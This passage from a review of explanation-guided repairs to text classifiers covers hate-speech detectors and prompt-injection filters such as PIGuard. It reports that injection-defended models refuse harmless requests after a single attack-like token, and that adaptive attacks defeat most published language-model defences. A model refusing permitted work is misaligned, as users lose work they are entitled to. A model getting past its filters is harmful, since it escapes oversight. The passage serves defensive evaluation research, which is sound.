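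Before the classifier's release, staff tried to make it fail and found two more faults. It gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training texts were short tweets. It also gave too much weight to words such as "black", which could lead it to flag a harmless sentence like "I hate black cats!"

### New data and measured gains

To reduce the classifier's reaction to group names, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labeled the sentence hateful when the subject was a group's name and harmless when it was an object such as "black blanket". They believe this contrast teaches the classifier that neither a negative word nor a group's name is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful. But the templates they describe include no harmless sentence about a group, so it isn't clear how the classifier would learn that a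 group's name isn't enough. Tests by Sen and colleagues showed that training only on changes to group names can increase false positives.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, on texts from OpenAI's services. Each column adds data to the one before, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| Category | About 90,000 public texts | Plus 69,000 synthetic texts | Plus 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's services |
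|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

For hate, the synthetic texts added 0.134 and the texts from OpenAI's services added another 0.292. For self-harm, the synthetic texts made little difference, and for graphic violence they made the classifier worse. The researchers always added the service texts last, so the figures don't show whether synthetic texts would still help a classifier already trained on the service texts.

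Markov and colleagues say that the templates reduced bias to some degree, but they give no false-positive rates for texts that mention particular groups, so they don't show whether the repair worked. They acknowledge that the classifier could still give a text a higher hate score if it contained "gay" and a higher sexual score if it contained "her".

OpenAI used active learning to choose which texts from its service to label. This method uses the classifier's scores and no explanations. It takes some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. Undesired texts are rare, so this saves a lot of work. In one test, 0.17% of randomly chosen texts were hateful, compared with 3.09% of those chosen by active learning. After three rounds of about 2,000 new texts each, active learning had improved the classifier more than random choice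 in every category.

About 60% of the texts chosen this way were harmless. The classifier had presumably wrongly suspected many of them, so adding them with the correct label would weaken shortcuts that nobody had identified. It is therefore hard to attribute much of the gains to explanations. Markov and colleagues report no result for input reduction by itself. A fair test would compare classifiers trained with and without the data that input reduction led the researchers to add.

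The researchers also tried training the network to form similar internal representations of public texts and service texts. This raised the hate score from 0.417 to 0.491 when they had only public data, but lowered it from 0.551 to 0.476 after they added the synthetic texts. Adding a very large amount of synthetic text without checking its labels also made performance worse.

All these gains were measured on stored samples of text. Because the samples came from real use, they are better evidence than a public benchmark, but the paper does not report how many texts the running service wrongly flagged or missed before and after a repair. The figures also describe an older model than the one OpenAI released in September 2024, which is built on GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text.

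### Filters that react to "ignore"

Some security filters react to single words in much the same way. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a text, such as an email or a web page, for a language model to read and follow. Developers often put a small classifier in front of the model to catch such texts. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) showed that these filters raise false alarms over words common in attacks. One popular filter flagged a programmer's question about whether it was all right to ignore a warning.

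To measure the problem, Li and Liu built a test called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of harmless texts and again in a collection of attacks, then compared the ranks:

rank difference = rank in harmless texts − rank in attacks

Words are ranked by frequency, with the most frequent at 1, so a word ranked 3,000th in harmless texts and 50th in attacks has a difference of 2,950. The researchers took the words with large differences, and the language model GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed those that had little to do with attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words. After further checks by the model and by people, the test had 339 sentences, 113 for each of these three types. Because all the sentences are harmless, any alarm a filter raises on them is a false positive.

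The researchers found the words for their repair differently, by training a DeBERTa classifier (a relative of BERT) and giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier labeled an attack was suspect. This is about the simplest possible test of sufficiency, because the classifier receives each token without context. The test produces no attribution scores and takes only one run per token.

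Li and Liu then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts, each using a random combination of one to three suspect tokens. They added these texts to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The table shows the effect on two versions of the filter. The second version's training data also included 435 samples generated to cover formats rare in the original data, such as emails and spreadsheets.

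| Training data | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on other harmless texts | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Original, repaired | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
| With extra formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With extra formats, repaired | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The repair cut false alarms on NotInject by more than half in both versions, and detection rose slightly. A new shortcut can arise easily, as the third row shows. Fewer than 500 extra samples in a collection of about 77,000 texts improved detection but raised false alarms on NotInject by 11 points.

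Training from scratch was important. When the researchers instead continued training the existing classifier on the new texts, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject. An earlier method for reducing shortcuts lowered the false alarm rate to 13.3%, but the filter then caught only 65.5% of injections.

These results have two weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the repair texts and the test sentences from the same instructions, so NotInject is close to an in-domain test for the repaired filter. The main comparison also lacks a version with 1,000 ordinary harmless texts added, the kind of control that Dixon and colleagues used for Wikipedia comments, so some of the improvement could come from having more harmless examples of any sort.

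Li and Liu report that their filter beats the best open rival by 30.8%, but this is a relative improvement. Their filter's average accuracy was 83.5% and the rival's was 63.8%, a difference of about 20 percentage points. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the version published at a conference, gives the figure as 30.4%.

The filter was renamed PIGuard because of licensing problems, according to its Hugging Face page, which lists 18,276 downloads in one month. PIGuard is the default model for this filter in Mozilla.ai's guardrail toolkit, according to the documentation page *InjecGuard*. Developers can therefore deploy it easily, though downloads don't show how many have done so or how well it works for them.

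### PIGuard on texts from software tools

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 filters on the texts an AI agent would receive. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a calendar or an email account, and a filter may screen everything those tools return. Liu ran the tools for two sets of simulated tasks with no attacks present, so every alarm was false.

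PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the tool outputs in the first set and 11.0% in the second. If one flag is enough to stop a task, it would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks in the first set and 20.9% in the second. It flagged a short confirmation that a password had changed, with a score of 1.00.

Formatting caused some of the false alarms. When Liu removed the field names that software adds to each record, PIGuard's false alarms on a related set of outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while detection stayed at about 74%. Removing the markup from software documentation lowered false alarms from 24.6% to 5.6%. Checking tokens one at a time is unlikely to reveal a reaction to the layout of a whole record, so the repair may never have addressed this shortcut.

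Liu also set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard then caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a public benchmark, but only 2.1% of those in the first set of agent tasks. Its published training data contained 1,116 labelled BIPIA texts. Liu's test attacks were not among them, but came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. Li and Liu had used BIPIA in their own detection test, so the detection rates in their table may also be too high.

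The same tests covered two generations of a filter from Meta. On the first set of tasks, Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of harmless outputs and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6%. With thresholds set at 1% false alarms, detection rose from 9.5% to 69.4%. This improvement is much bigger than those from most of the repairs described earlier, but Liu does not examine what Meta changed, so the result does not show whether explanations helped.

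### Harmless texts from a different source

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested more directly whether this kind of repair carries over to new texts. The best of several filters they trained had an F1 score of 0.988 on familiar data. They then tested it on harmless prompts that resemble attacks or discuss security. It flagged 48% of the 600 prompts written for the test and 31% of the 872 they selected by topic from public collections. These prompts are difficult by design, so the rates don't estimate how often the filter would flag harmless prompts in ordinary traffic.

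When Shire and Kim added harmless look-alike texts to the training data, false alarms almost disappeared on the prompts written for the test. On prompts from public collections, the false alarm rate stayed far above the researchers' 10% target, and adding more look-alikes did not help. Changing the threshold was not enough either. Before the repair, about a third of the harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also have let through many attacks.

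PIGuard's repair also relied on harmless texts written for the purpose. Shire and Kim did not test PIGuard, but their results suggest that Li and Liu's improvement on NotInject could be much larger than the improvement for real users. Harmless texts taken from the filter's own traffic might work better, though Shire and Kim have not tried training on prompts from the same sources as their public test prompts. They suspect that the filters rely on superficial features but say they have not checked this with attribution methods. Such a check could show which features the new training texts need to cover.

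NotInject has become easy for some newer models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms on it for LLaDA-Guard and five for Qwen3Guard. A low rate of false alarms means little, however, without a test of detection. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of NotInject's 339 sentences but caught just 28.3% of injections.

Training a language model to resist injections without a separate filter can create similar shortcuts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that inserting one token common in attacks raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%. On reasoning tasks, the models also rejected fewer than 10% of harmless requests in the usual position but up to 90% of similar requests placed later in the prompt.

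### An audit of a web-traffic classifier

Security teams also use text classifiers to detect malicious web requests and addresses. In the doctoral dissertation *Rigorous Evaluation*, Gniewkowski (2025) audited such classifiers with SHAP, changed the network and repeated the measurements. The results come from tests on four public data collections, not from a system in service.

The audit began with a simple model that counts tokens. Gniewkowski used SHAP to find the model's five most important tokens in each collection, then trained a small decision tree on only those five. On requests to an online shop, the tree had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.99 for the full model. On two other collections, the tree scored 0.96. Some of the five tokens were related to attacks, but others reflected quirks of the data. A near-perfect test score on these collections is therefore weak evidence that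 a model can recognise attacks elsewhere.

A second model used RoBERTa to turn each request into a vector (a list of numbers) and a separate classifier to label the vector. On the shop data, SHAP gave high scores to many tokens that suggest an attack, but also fairly high scores to "HTTP" and "cache", which are unrelated to attacks.

To repair this model, Gniewkowski trained RoBERTa further on pairs of requests. If d is the distance between their vectors, which can range from 0 to 2, the loss for a pair is

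½ × d² if the two requests have the same label

½ × (0.5 − d)² if the labels differ and d is below 0.5, and otherwise 0

Two malicious requests at a distance of 0.4 add 0.08 to the loss, so training pulls them together. A malicious and a harmless request at the same distance add 0.005, and training pushes them apart to a distance of 0.5. Another term in the loss keeps the new vectors close to the old ones, which preserves what RoBERTa had already learned.

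In the second round of measurements, with labels for half of the original training data, F1 rose from 0.954 to 0.980 on a collection of web addresses but fell from 0.980 to 0.966 on the shop data. Gniewkowski suggests that the second model may have lost some shortcuts that had raised its score on the shop data. The new vectors also made it easier to recognise unfamiliar kinds of traffic, which a security team could then send to a person for review.

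After the repair, SHAP scores on the shop data shifted towards tokens that matter in attacks, and "HTTP" dropped out of the top 24. But "cache" kept its influence. It had ranked seventh, and now "Cache" and "cache" ranked ninth and tenth. The new loss uses only the labels, so if "cache" is more common in one class, pulling that class together can preserve the shortcut. Gniewkowski recommends masking such tokens during training and then repeating the audit. Deleting "cache" from a sample of requests and counting how many decisions change would also help, since SHAP scores alone don't show how many errors the token causes.

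The repair did not help the classifier on data from other collections. Gniewkowski trained it on one collection and tested it on another, in all 12 combinations. With the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, the repaired version flagged between 73% and 99% of harmless texts. This rate was higher than before the repair in eight of the 12 combinations. Performance recovered when Gniewkowski left the repaired RoBERTa unchanged and retrained the final classifier on labels from the new collection. A security team that adopted the model would therefore still have to label some of its own traffic.

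## What would show that a repaired classifier is more robust

Gniewkowski's repaired classifier did well on familiar web addresses but badly on data from other collections, so one good test result cannot show that a repair worked. The table compares what the main study in each of the eight cases tested.

| Study | Weakness | Repair | Baseline | Kind of test | Runs or networks | New attack on the repaired classifier |
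|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues | Planted tokens | None | Training without the tokens | Ranking of the planted tokens | 1 run | No repair |
| Kumbam and colleagues | Words with high LIME scores | None | Accuracy before the attack | Edited posts | 3 kinds of network | No repair |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Group names | Penalty on their scores | Plain BERT, deletion of the names | News articles, a second forum | 10 runs | No |
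| Wang and colleagues | Group names | Penalties using several explanation methods | No penalty, training on swapped names | Swapped names, gaps in error rates | 2 trained networks | No |
| Joshi and colleagues | Reliance on words people don't mark as reasons | Penalty using marked words | Labels only | Unfamiliar reviews, edited reviews, templates | 3 runs | No |
| Bayer and colleagues | Words behind errors | Training on texts with those words | No added texts, other attacks | Adversarial GLUE | Not reported | No |
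| Marks and colleagues | Gender in biographies | Removal of 55 internal features | Random features, balanced training data | Balanced biographies | 2 language models | No |
| Markov and colleagues | Phrases and symbols with too much influence | New training data | Less training data | Texts from OpenAI's services | 3 runs | Staff tried to make it fail before release |

Six of the eight studies repaired a classifier. In four of them (on group names, marked words and words behind errors), the score on ordinary test texts changed by about two points or less, while the score the repair targeted changed much more. An ordinary test set is therefore a poor way to check whether such a repair worked.

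For three of the six explanation-based repairs, researchers also tested a simpler alternative, and it did about as well or better on the targeted measure. Deleting group names cut false positives on news articles as much as the strong penalty did, training on swapped names reduced individual unfairness more than a penalty did, and deleting pronouns worked as well as removing internal features.

The studies differ most in their measures of success. Some used false positives, and others used accuracy on unfamiliar texts or the effect of swapping a name, so nobody can rank the repairs by comparing their gains. OpenAI's staff tried to make their classifier fail before its release, but none of the six studies measured how well a repaired classifier withstood attacks designed to fool it.

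### Controls and simple baselines

If a developer penalises 25 words chosen by an explanation method and the classifier then makes fewer mistakes, the choice of words may not be the reason. Any penalty changes how a network trains, and Ferreira and colleagues suspected that theirs helped mainly by preventing bad training runs. A control would apply the same strength of penalty to several random sets of 25 other words that are about equally frequent. If the random penalties help as much, the explanation method did not contribute to the improvement.

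When a repair adds new training texts, the control is to add the same number of ordinary texts instead. Dixon and colleagues included this control, but Li and Liu did not. For their own controls, Marks and colleagues removed random internal features, and Ross and colleagues shuffled their written explanations.

A random control can show that the choice of words mattered, but not that choosing them required an explanation method. Testing that also requires a simple baseline, such as deleting words from an obvious list. The simplest baseline is the old classifier with a new threshold. If a repaired detector catches more hate speech but also flags more posts, the developer should lower the old detector's threshold until both flag the same number, and compare how many hateful posts each one catches.

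### HateCheck and its successors

The best-known collection of functional tests (sets of short texts that each check one ability) for hate speech is HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. They based it partly on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, according to *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022). It has 3,728 texts in 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover different forms of hate, and 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hate. Many texts come from templates with a gap for the name of a group. The suite covers women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

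| Ability tested | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an implicit insult | "[group] belong in a zoo." | Hateful |
| Recognising hate in a negated sentence | "[group] lives do not matter." | Hateful |
| Accepting the denial of a hateful claim | "No [group] deserves to die." | Harmless |
| Accepting criticism of a hateful remark | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | Harmless |
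| Accepting praise of a group | "I love [group]." | Harmless |
| Accepting abuse of an object | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | Harmless |

A detector that flags every mention of a group would pass the first two tests and fail the next three. Separate scores for each test would reveal that pattern, which an average over all the texts could hide. After testing several detectors, Röttger and colleagues suggested training them on more examples of negated hate, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate, often by quoting it). *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes their warning that such examples could introduce new biases.

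Later projects extended the tests to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, and *SGHateCheck* (2024) covers Singapore's four main languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and evaluated twelve language models on its own tests and those from *SGHateCheck*. OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken, scored highest in all eight languages, with F1 scores from 80 to 89. Without further training, the models did worst on counter-speech and also struggled with negated hateful statements.

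Ng and colleagues then trained the open models on social media posts. One model, Gemma, improved its F1 score from 83.1 to 88.7 in Vietnamese but fell from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues suggest that the Mandarin tests contain disguised spellings that were rare in the training posts. The training would have seemed successful if Gemma had been tested only in Vietnamese.

### Confirming the labels

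Every functional test and every attack depends on the stated label being correct, and the evidence on word substitutions showed how often it can be wrong. A developer who doesn't check the labels may try to fix behaviour that was already correct.

For *SEAHateCheck*, three native speakers judged each text in a sample of 16,415. Ng and colleagues kept a text only if all three agreed with the intended label and nobody found it unnatural or dependent on missing context. This left 13,579 texts.

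Checking a test's labels less strictly limits what the test can measure. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new texts for 24 of HateCheck's tests and another model to filter them. People who labelled a sample of the texts that passed the filter agreed with the intended label for 92.65% of them. A detector that always agreed with those people would therefore score only about 93%, so a repair that raised the score from 92% to 95% might not be an improvement.

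### What passing HateCheck cannot show

The new texts by Jin and colleagues exposed faults that HateCheck had missed. The researchers tested HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on abusive language. On three of the tests for hateful texts, its accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower on the new texts than on HateCheck's. HateBERT failed to flag even simple expressions of contempt when they contained no slur or swear word.

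HateBERT also gave higher hate scores to HateCheck's texts than to the new ones. Its average score was 0.91 for HateCheck's hateful texts and 0.63 for its harmless ones, compared with 0.77 and 0.36 for the new texts. Some of its success on HateCheck's hateful texts may therefore have come from giving high scores to short, template-like sentences about groups.

Passing is even weaker evidence of robustness if the developer trained the classifier on similar tests. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT on parts of HateCheck and tested it on the parts they had left out. Accuracy rose when they left out a single test or group, but not when they left out a whole class of related tests, such as all those involving negation, and the F1 score on real tweets fell. In one harmless tweet, the writer had put spaces between the letters of a request for a scholarship. After the HateCheck training, the classifier's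 probability for the correct label dropped from 98% to 1%. Every HateCheck text with such spacing is hateful, so the classifier had probably learned to use the spacing as a new shortcut.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* points out that even an untouched test suite does not measure how a classifier handles groups, languages or combinations of abilities that the suite leaves out. A failed functional test is good evidence of a fault, but a classifier can pass and still have faults that the test did not reveal.

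### Testing on ordinary traffic

A developer who tests a repair only on familiar data or templates may wrongly conclude that it will help on a real platform. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HateDay* with 240,000 randomly chosen tweets, all posted on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three people labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

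They ran publicly available detectors on these tweets, on existing research datasets and on HateCheck. The average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this gap arises because average precision depends on how common hate speech is. A detector that ranked texts at random would score about 0.7% on the tweets but well over 50% on HateCheck, where most texts are hateful.

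Comparing detectors on the same texts avoids this problem. On English HateCheck, the language model Llama 3.1 scored 88.5% and the best open-source hate-speech detector scored 82.2%. On random English tweets, Llama scored 4.6% and the detector 9.0%. A developer who relied on HateCheck would have chosen Llama, which did worse on the random tweets.

The false alarms show why the random tweets were difficult. On average, 32.3% of the 50 tweets with the highest hate scores were offensive but not hateful. Other false alarms reported or quoted hate speech, much like the counter-speech that the models in *SEAHateCheck* had trouble classifying. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the public detectors they tested make too many mistakes to moderate posts without human review.

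### One million posts

Because hate speech is rare, a small change in the false-positive rate can matter more than a large change in the detection rate. Suppose a platform receives one million posts and 1% are hateful, a rate within the range that Tonneau and colleagues found. Then 10,000 posts are hateful and 990,000 are harmless. The table compares a hypothetical detector with two possible repairs. The benchmark in the third row contains equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

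| | Before | After repair A | After repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hateful posts detected | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Share of harmless posts flagged | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Accuracy on the balanced benchmark | 89.0% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
| Hateful posts caught | 8,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Hateful posts missed | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 19,800 | 39,600 | 9,900 |
| Precision on the platform | 28.8% | 18.5% | 41.4% |
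| F1 on the platform | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

Before the repair, 8,000 of the 27,800 flagged posts are hateful, a precision of 28.8%. Repair A raises benchmark accuracy by four points and halves the number of missed posts. But it flags 19,800 more harmless posts, about 20 for every extra hateful post it catches. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, many more people lose harmless posts. If moderators check every flag, they have to read 48,600 posts instead of 27,800.

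Repair B looks like a failure on the benchmark but halves false alarms. It also misses 1,000 more hateful posts, which could be unacceptable if many of them are threats. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how many moderators are available, and benchmark accuracy measures neither.

The developer can also work out in advance what false-positive rate is acceptable. If the repaired classifier is to detect 90% of hateful posts without losing precision, its false-positive rate can rise only from 2% to 2.25%. A test therefore has to measure both missed hateful posts and false positives, the latter very accurately.

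Some benchmarks can't measure false positives. Abusaqer and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, raised accuracy from 95.02% to 96.04% in sorting hateful tweets by the kind of group they target. They had removed every harmless tweet from the data, so the result doesn't show how often the new classifier would flag harmless posts.

### Enough texts and enough training runs

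To measure a false-positive rate of 2% to within a quarter of a percentage point, a developer needs about 12,000 harmless texts:

texts needed ≈ 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 12,000

Hateful texts are rare in a random sample. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, a sample of 20,000 contains about 140 hateful ones. A detection rate of 80% measured on 140 tweets has a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way, so the sample could easily fail to show a real improvement of five points. The developer can measure false positives on random traffic, where harmless texts are plentiful, and detection on a larger collection of hateful posts. That collection should not come only from a keyword search, because the search would leave out the coded posts that detectors are most likely to miss.

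Even with enough test texts, a repaired classifier may look better only because of a lucky training run. One gain that Joshi and colleagues found in three runs almost vanished when Ferreira and colleagues tried a similar repair in 15 runs. Testing many versions makes lucky results more likely. Joshi and colleagues compared 18 combinations of explanation method and distance with an unrepaired classifier on four unfamiliar datasets, for 72 comparisons in total. At their 5% significance threshold, one would expect three or four of these to look significant even if no combination helped. A developer who has tried many versions should therefore choose one and test it again on new texts with new training runs.

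### Attacking the repaired classifier

A repaired classifier may classify all the old adversarial examples correctly and still be easy to fool with new ones, because the repair has changed what the classifier relies on. Joshi and colleagues note that the edited reviews in their tests, unlike adversarial examples, were not designed to fool a particular classifier. The attacks in Adversarial GLUE were designed to fool particular networks, but not the ones that Bayer and colleagues had retrained.

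A defence can do well in its first evaluation and still fail against later attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences, mostly for image classifiers, although the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, whereas most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. These results do not show that repaired hate-speech detectors would fail in the same way, but they are a good reason not to rely on a repair's first evaluation alone.

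A fair test would give the attackers full knowledge of the repair. They would put equal effort into attacking the original classifier, the repaired one and the simple baseline. People who had not seen the original posts would check that successful edits were still hateful. For each classifier, the researchers could then report the share of hateful posts with at least one valid edit that got past it. If the share is the same before and after the repair, the repair has moved the weakness without reducing it. A low share would suggest that the repaired classifier is robust but not prove it, because a more skilled or patient attacker might do better.

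### Measuring again as language changes

A repair can also stop working without any deliberate attack, because people invent new insults and give old words new meanings. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) mention "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult in Britain. They tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and on 341 pairs of sentences, where the second sentence replaced a word in the first with a recent synonym. Six of the models labelled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs.

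Four of the models were versions of RoBERTa trained on successive rounds of texts that people had written to fool the previous version. A developer might repeatedly repair a detector in a similar way. The first-round version changed its label for 3.5% of the pairs, and the fourth-round version for 6.5%. The later versions also did no better on the Reddit posts. The difference in label changes is only about ten pairs, too few to show that repeated repair does harm, but there is no sign that it prepared the detector for new language.

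GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute such declines to changes in language, but most of this one may come from a change in the sample. The share of hateful posts seems to have fallen from about 50% to 29%, judging by the scores of a model that apparently labelled every post harmless. Even with its 2017 error rates, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.63 on a sample with that smaller share. Developers who repeat a test every year should report detection and false-positive rates separately, since these don't depend directly on how common hate speech is.

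They also compared the models' rankings on older benchmarks and on the two new tests. The rank correlation between HateCheck and the Reddit test was −0.27, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.13. The interval is too wide to show that good HateCheck scores predict bad results later, but the result gives developers no reason to rely on an old score, so repeating the measurement on recent posts is safer.

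### A checklist instead of a repair

Developers could also replace such a classifier with one whose decisions are easier to inspect. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model ten yes-or-no questions about each post. The questions include whether the post targets a protected group, uses a slur, dehumanises people or threatens harm, and whether the writer endorses the hateful content or is only quoting it. The model answers each question separately and does not decide whether the post is hate speech.

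A small decision tree then turns the ten answers into a label. Training the tree on labelled posts adapts it to a dataset's definition of hate speech. One branch might label a post hateful if it contains a slur, the writer endorses the slur and the post threatens harm. A moderator can read that rule, and changing it does not require retraining the language model.

Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with fine-tuning (training the language model directly on labelled posts). They used eight language models and three training datasets, and tested each version on four other datasets. The table shows the average AUC across those four datasets for two of the models.

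| Training data | Mistral 7B, checklist | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | Gemma 3 27B, checklist | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.885 | 0.890 | 0.870 | 0.889 |
| HateXplain | 0.885 | 0.862 | 0.883 | 0.864 |
| Stormfront | 0.854 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.862 |

Fine-tuning had the higher average in 16 of the 24 comparisons, and the checklist in the other 8. The checklist clearly beat asking the same models directly whether a post was hateful, except in a few tests with two of the Llama models. It did relatively well when the training data were HateXplain, winning five of eight comparisons. One of those wins, 0.901 against 0.658 for Mistral 24B, is so large that a bad fine-tuning run seems a likely explanation, and the results tables don't include the spread over repeated runs.

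Girón and colleagues describe the checklist as more robust mainly because of a different measure:

relative AUC = AUC on the new dataset ÷ AUC on the training dataset's own test set

A classifier can get a high relative AUC by doing badly on familiar data. A fine-tuned DeBERTa network had an AUC of 0.149 on HateXplain and an average of 0.288 on the other datasets, both far worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Yet its relative AUC was 194%, the highest in the study. The absolute scores are a better guide, and on those the checklist is competitive but not a clear improvement.

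The checklist is also slow. Answering all ten questions with Mistral 24B took 1.24 seconds per text on one graphics card, so one million posts would take about two weeks. Although anyone can read the tree, the language model's answers are as hard to explain as any other prediction. It might label a post as dehumanising just because the post names a certain group. The developer would still have to swap group names, check both kinds of error and let someone attack the system.

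### Using explanations only for diagnosis

Explanation methods are useful even if simpler repairs often work as well, because a developer can delete a troublesome word only after finding it. Few people would have guessed that a classifier of religious posts relied on "Posting", or that a moderation filter reacted to full stops. In both cases explanations revealed the fault, and the developer could then choose any repair. Comparing an explanation-based penalty with simple deletion can therefore slightly understate the value of explanations, because the list of words to delete may have come from one. Kennedy and colleagues, for example, chose their 25 words from the weights of a simple model.

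Diagnosis can also require less proof than repair. A wrong attribution score may lead a developer to spend a few minutes testing sentences with and without a word that doesn't matter, whereas users may suffer for months from the mistakes of a repair that only appeared to work. An explanation method that is right only half the time could therefore be very useful for suggesting possible weaknesses, as long as the developer tests each one directly.

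This argument does not justify trusting an explanation that reveals no faults, since LIME did not reveal one detector's strong reaction to "Muslims". Other diagnostic methods may also find the same faults with less effort. HateCheck can show, without attribution scores, that a detector mishandles negation, and Li and Liu found suspicious words by running their filter on one token at a time.

In a direct comparison, several teams would get the same flawed classifier and the same amount of time. Some teams would see explanations, while others would have only the classifier's mistakes and a set of functional tests. The researchers would count the faults that each team found and confirmed on new texts. None of the eight studies made this comparison, so the evidence that explanations help with diagnosis comes mostly from individual successes. Those successes are enough to justify trying explanations,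 which take little effort, but developers should also run functional tests.
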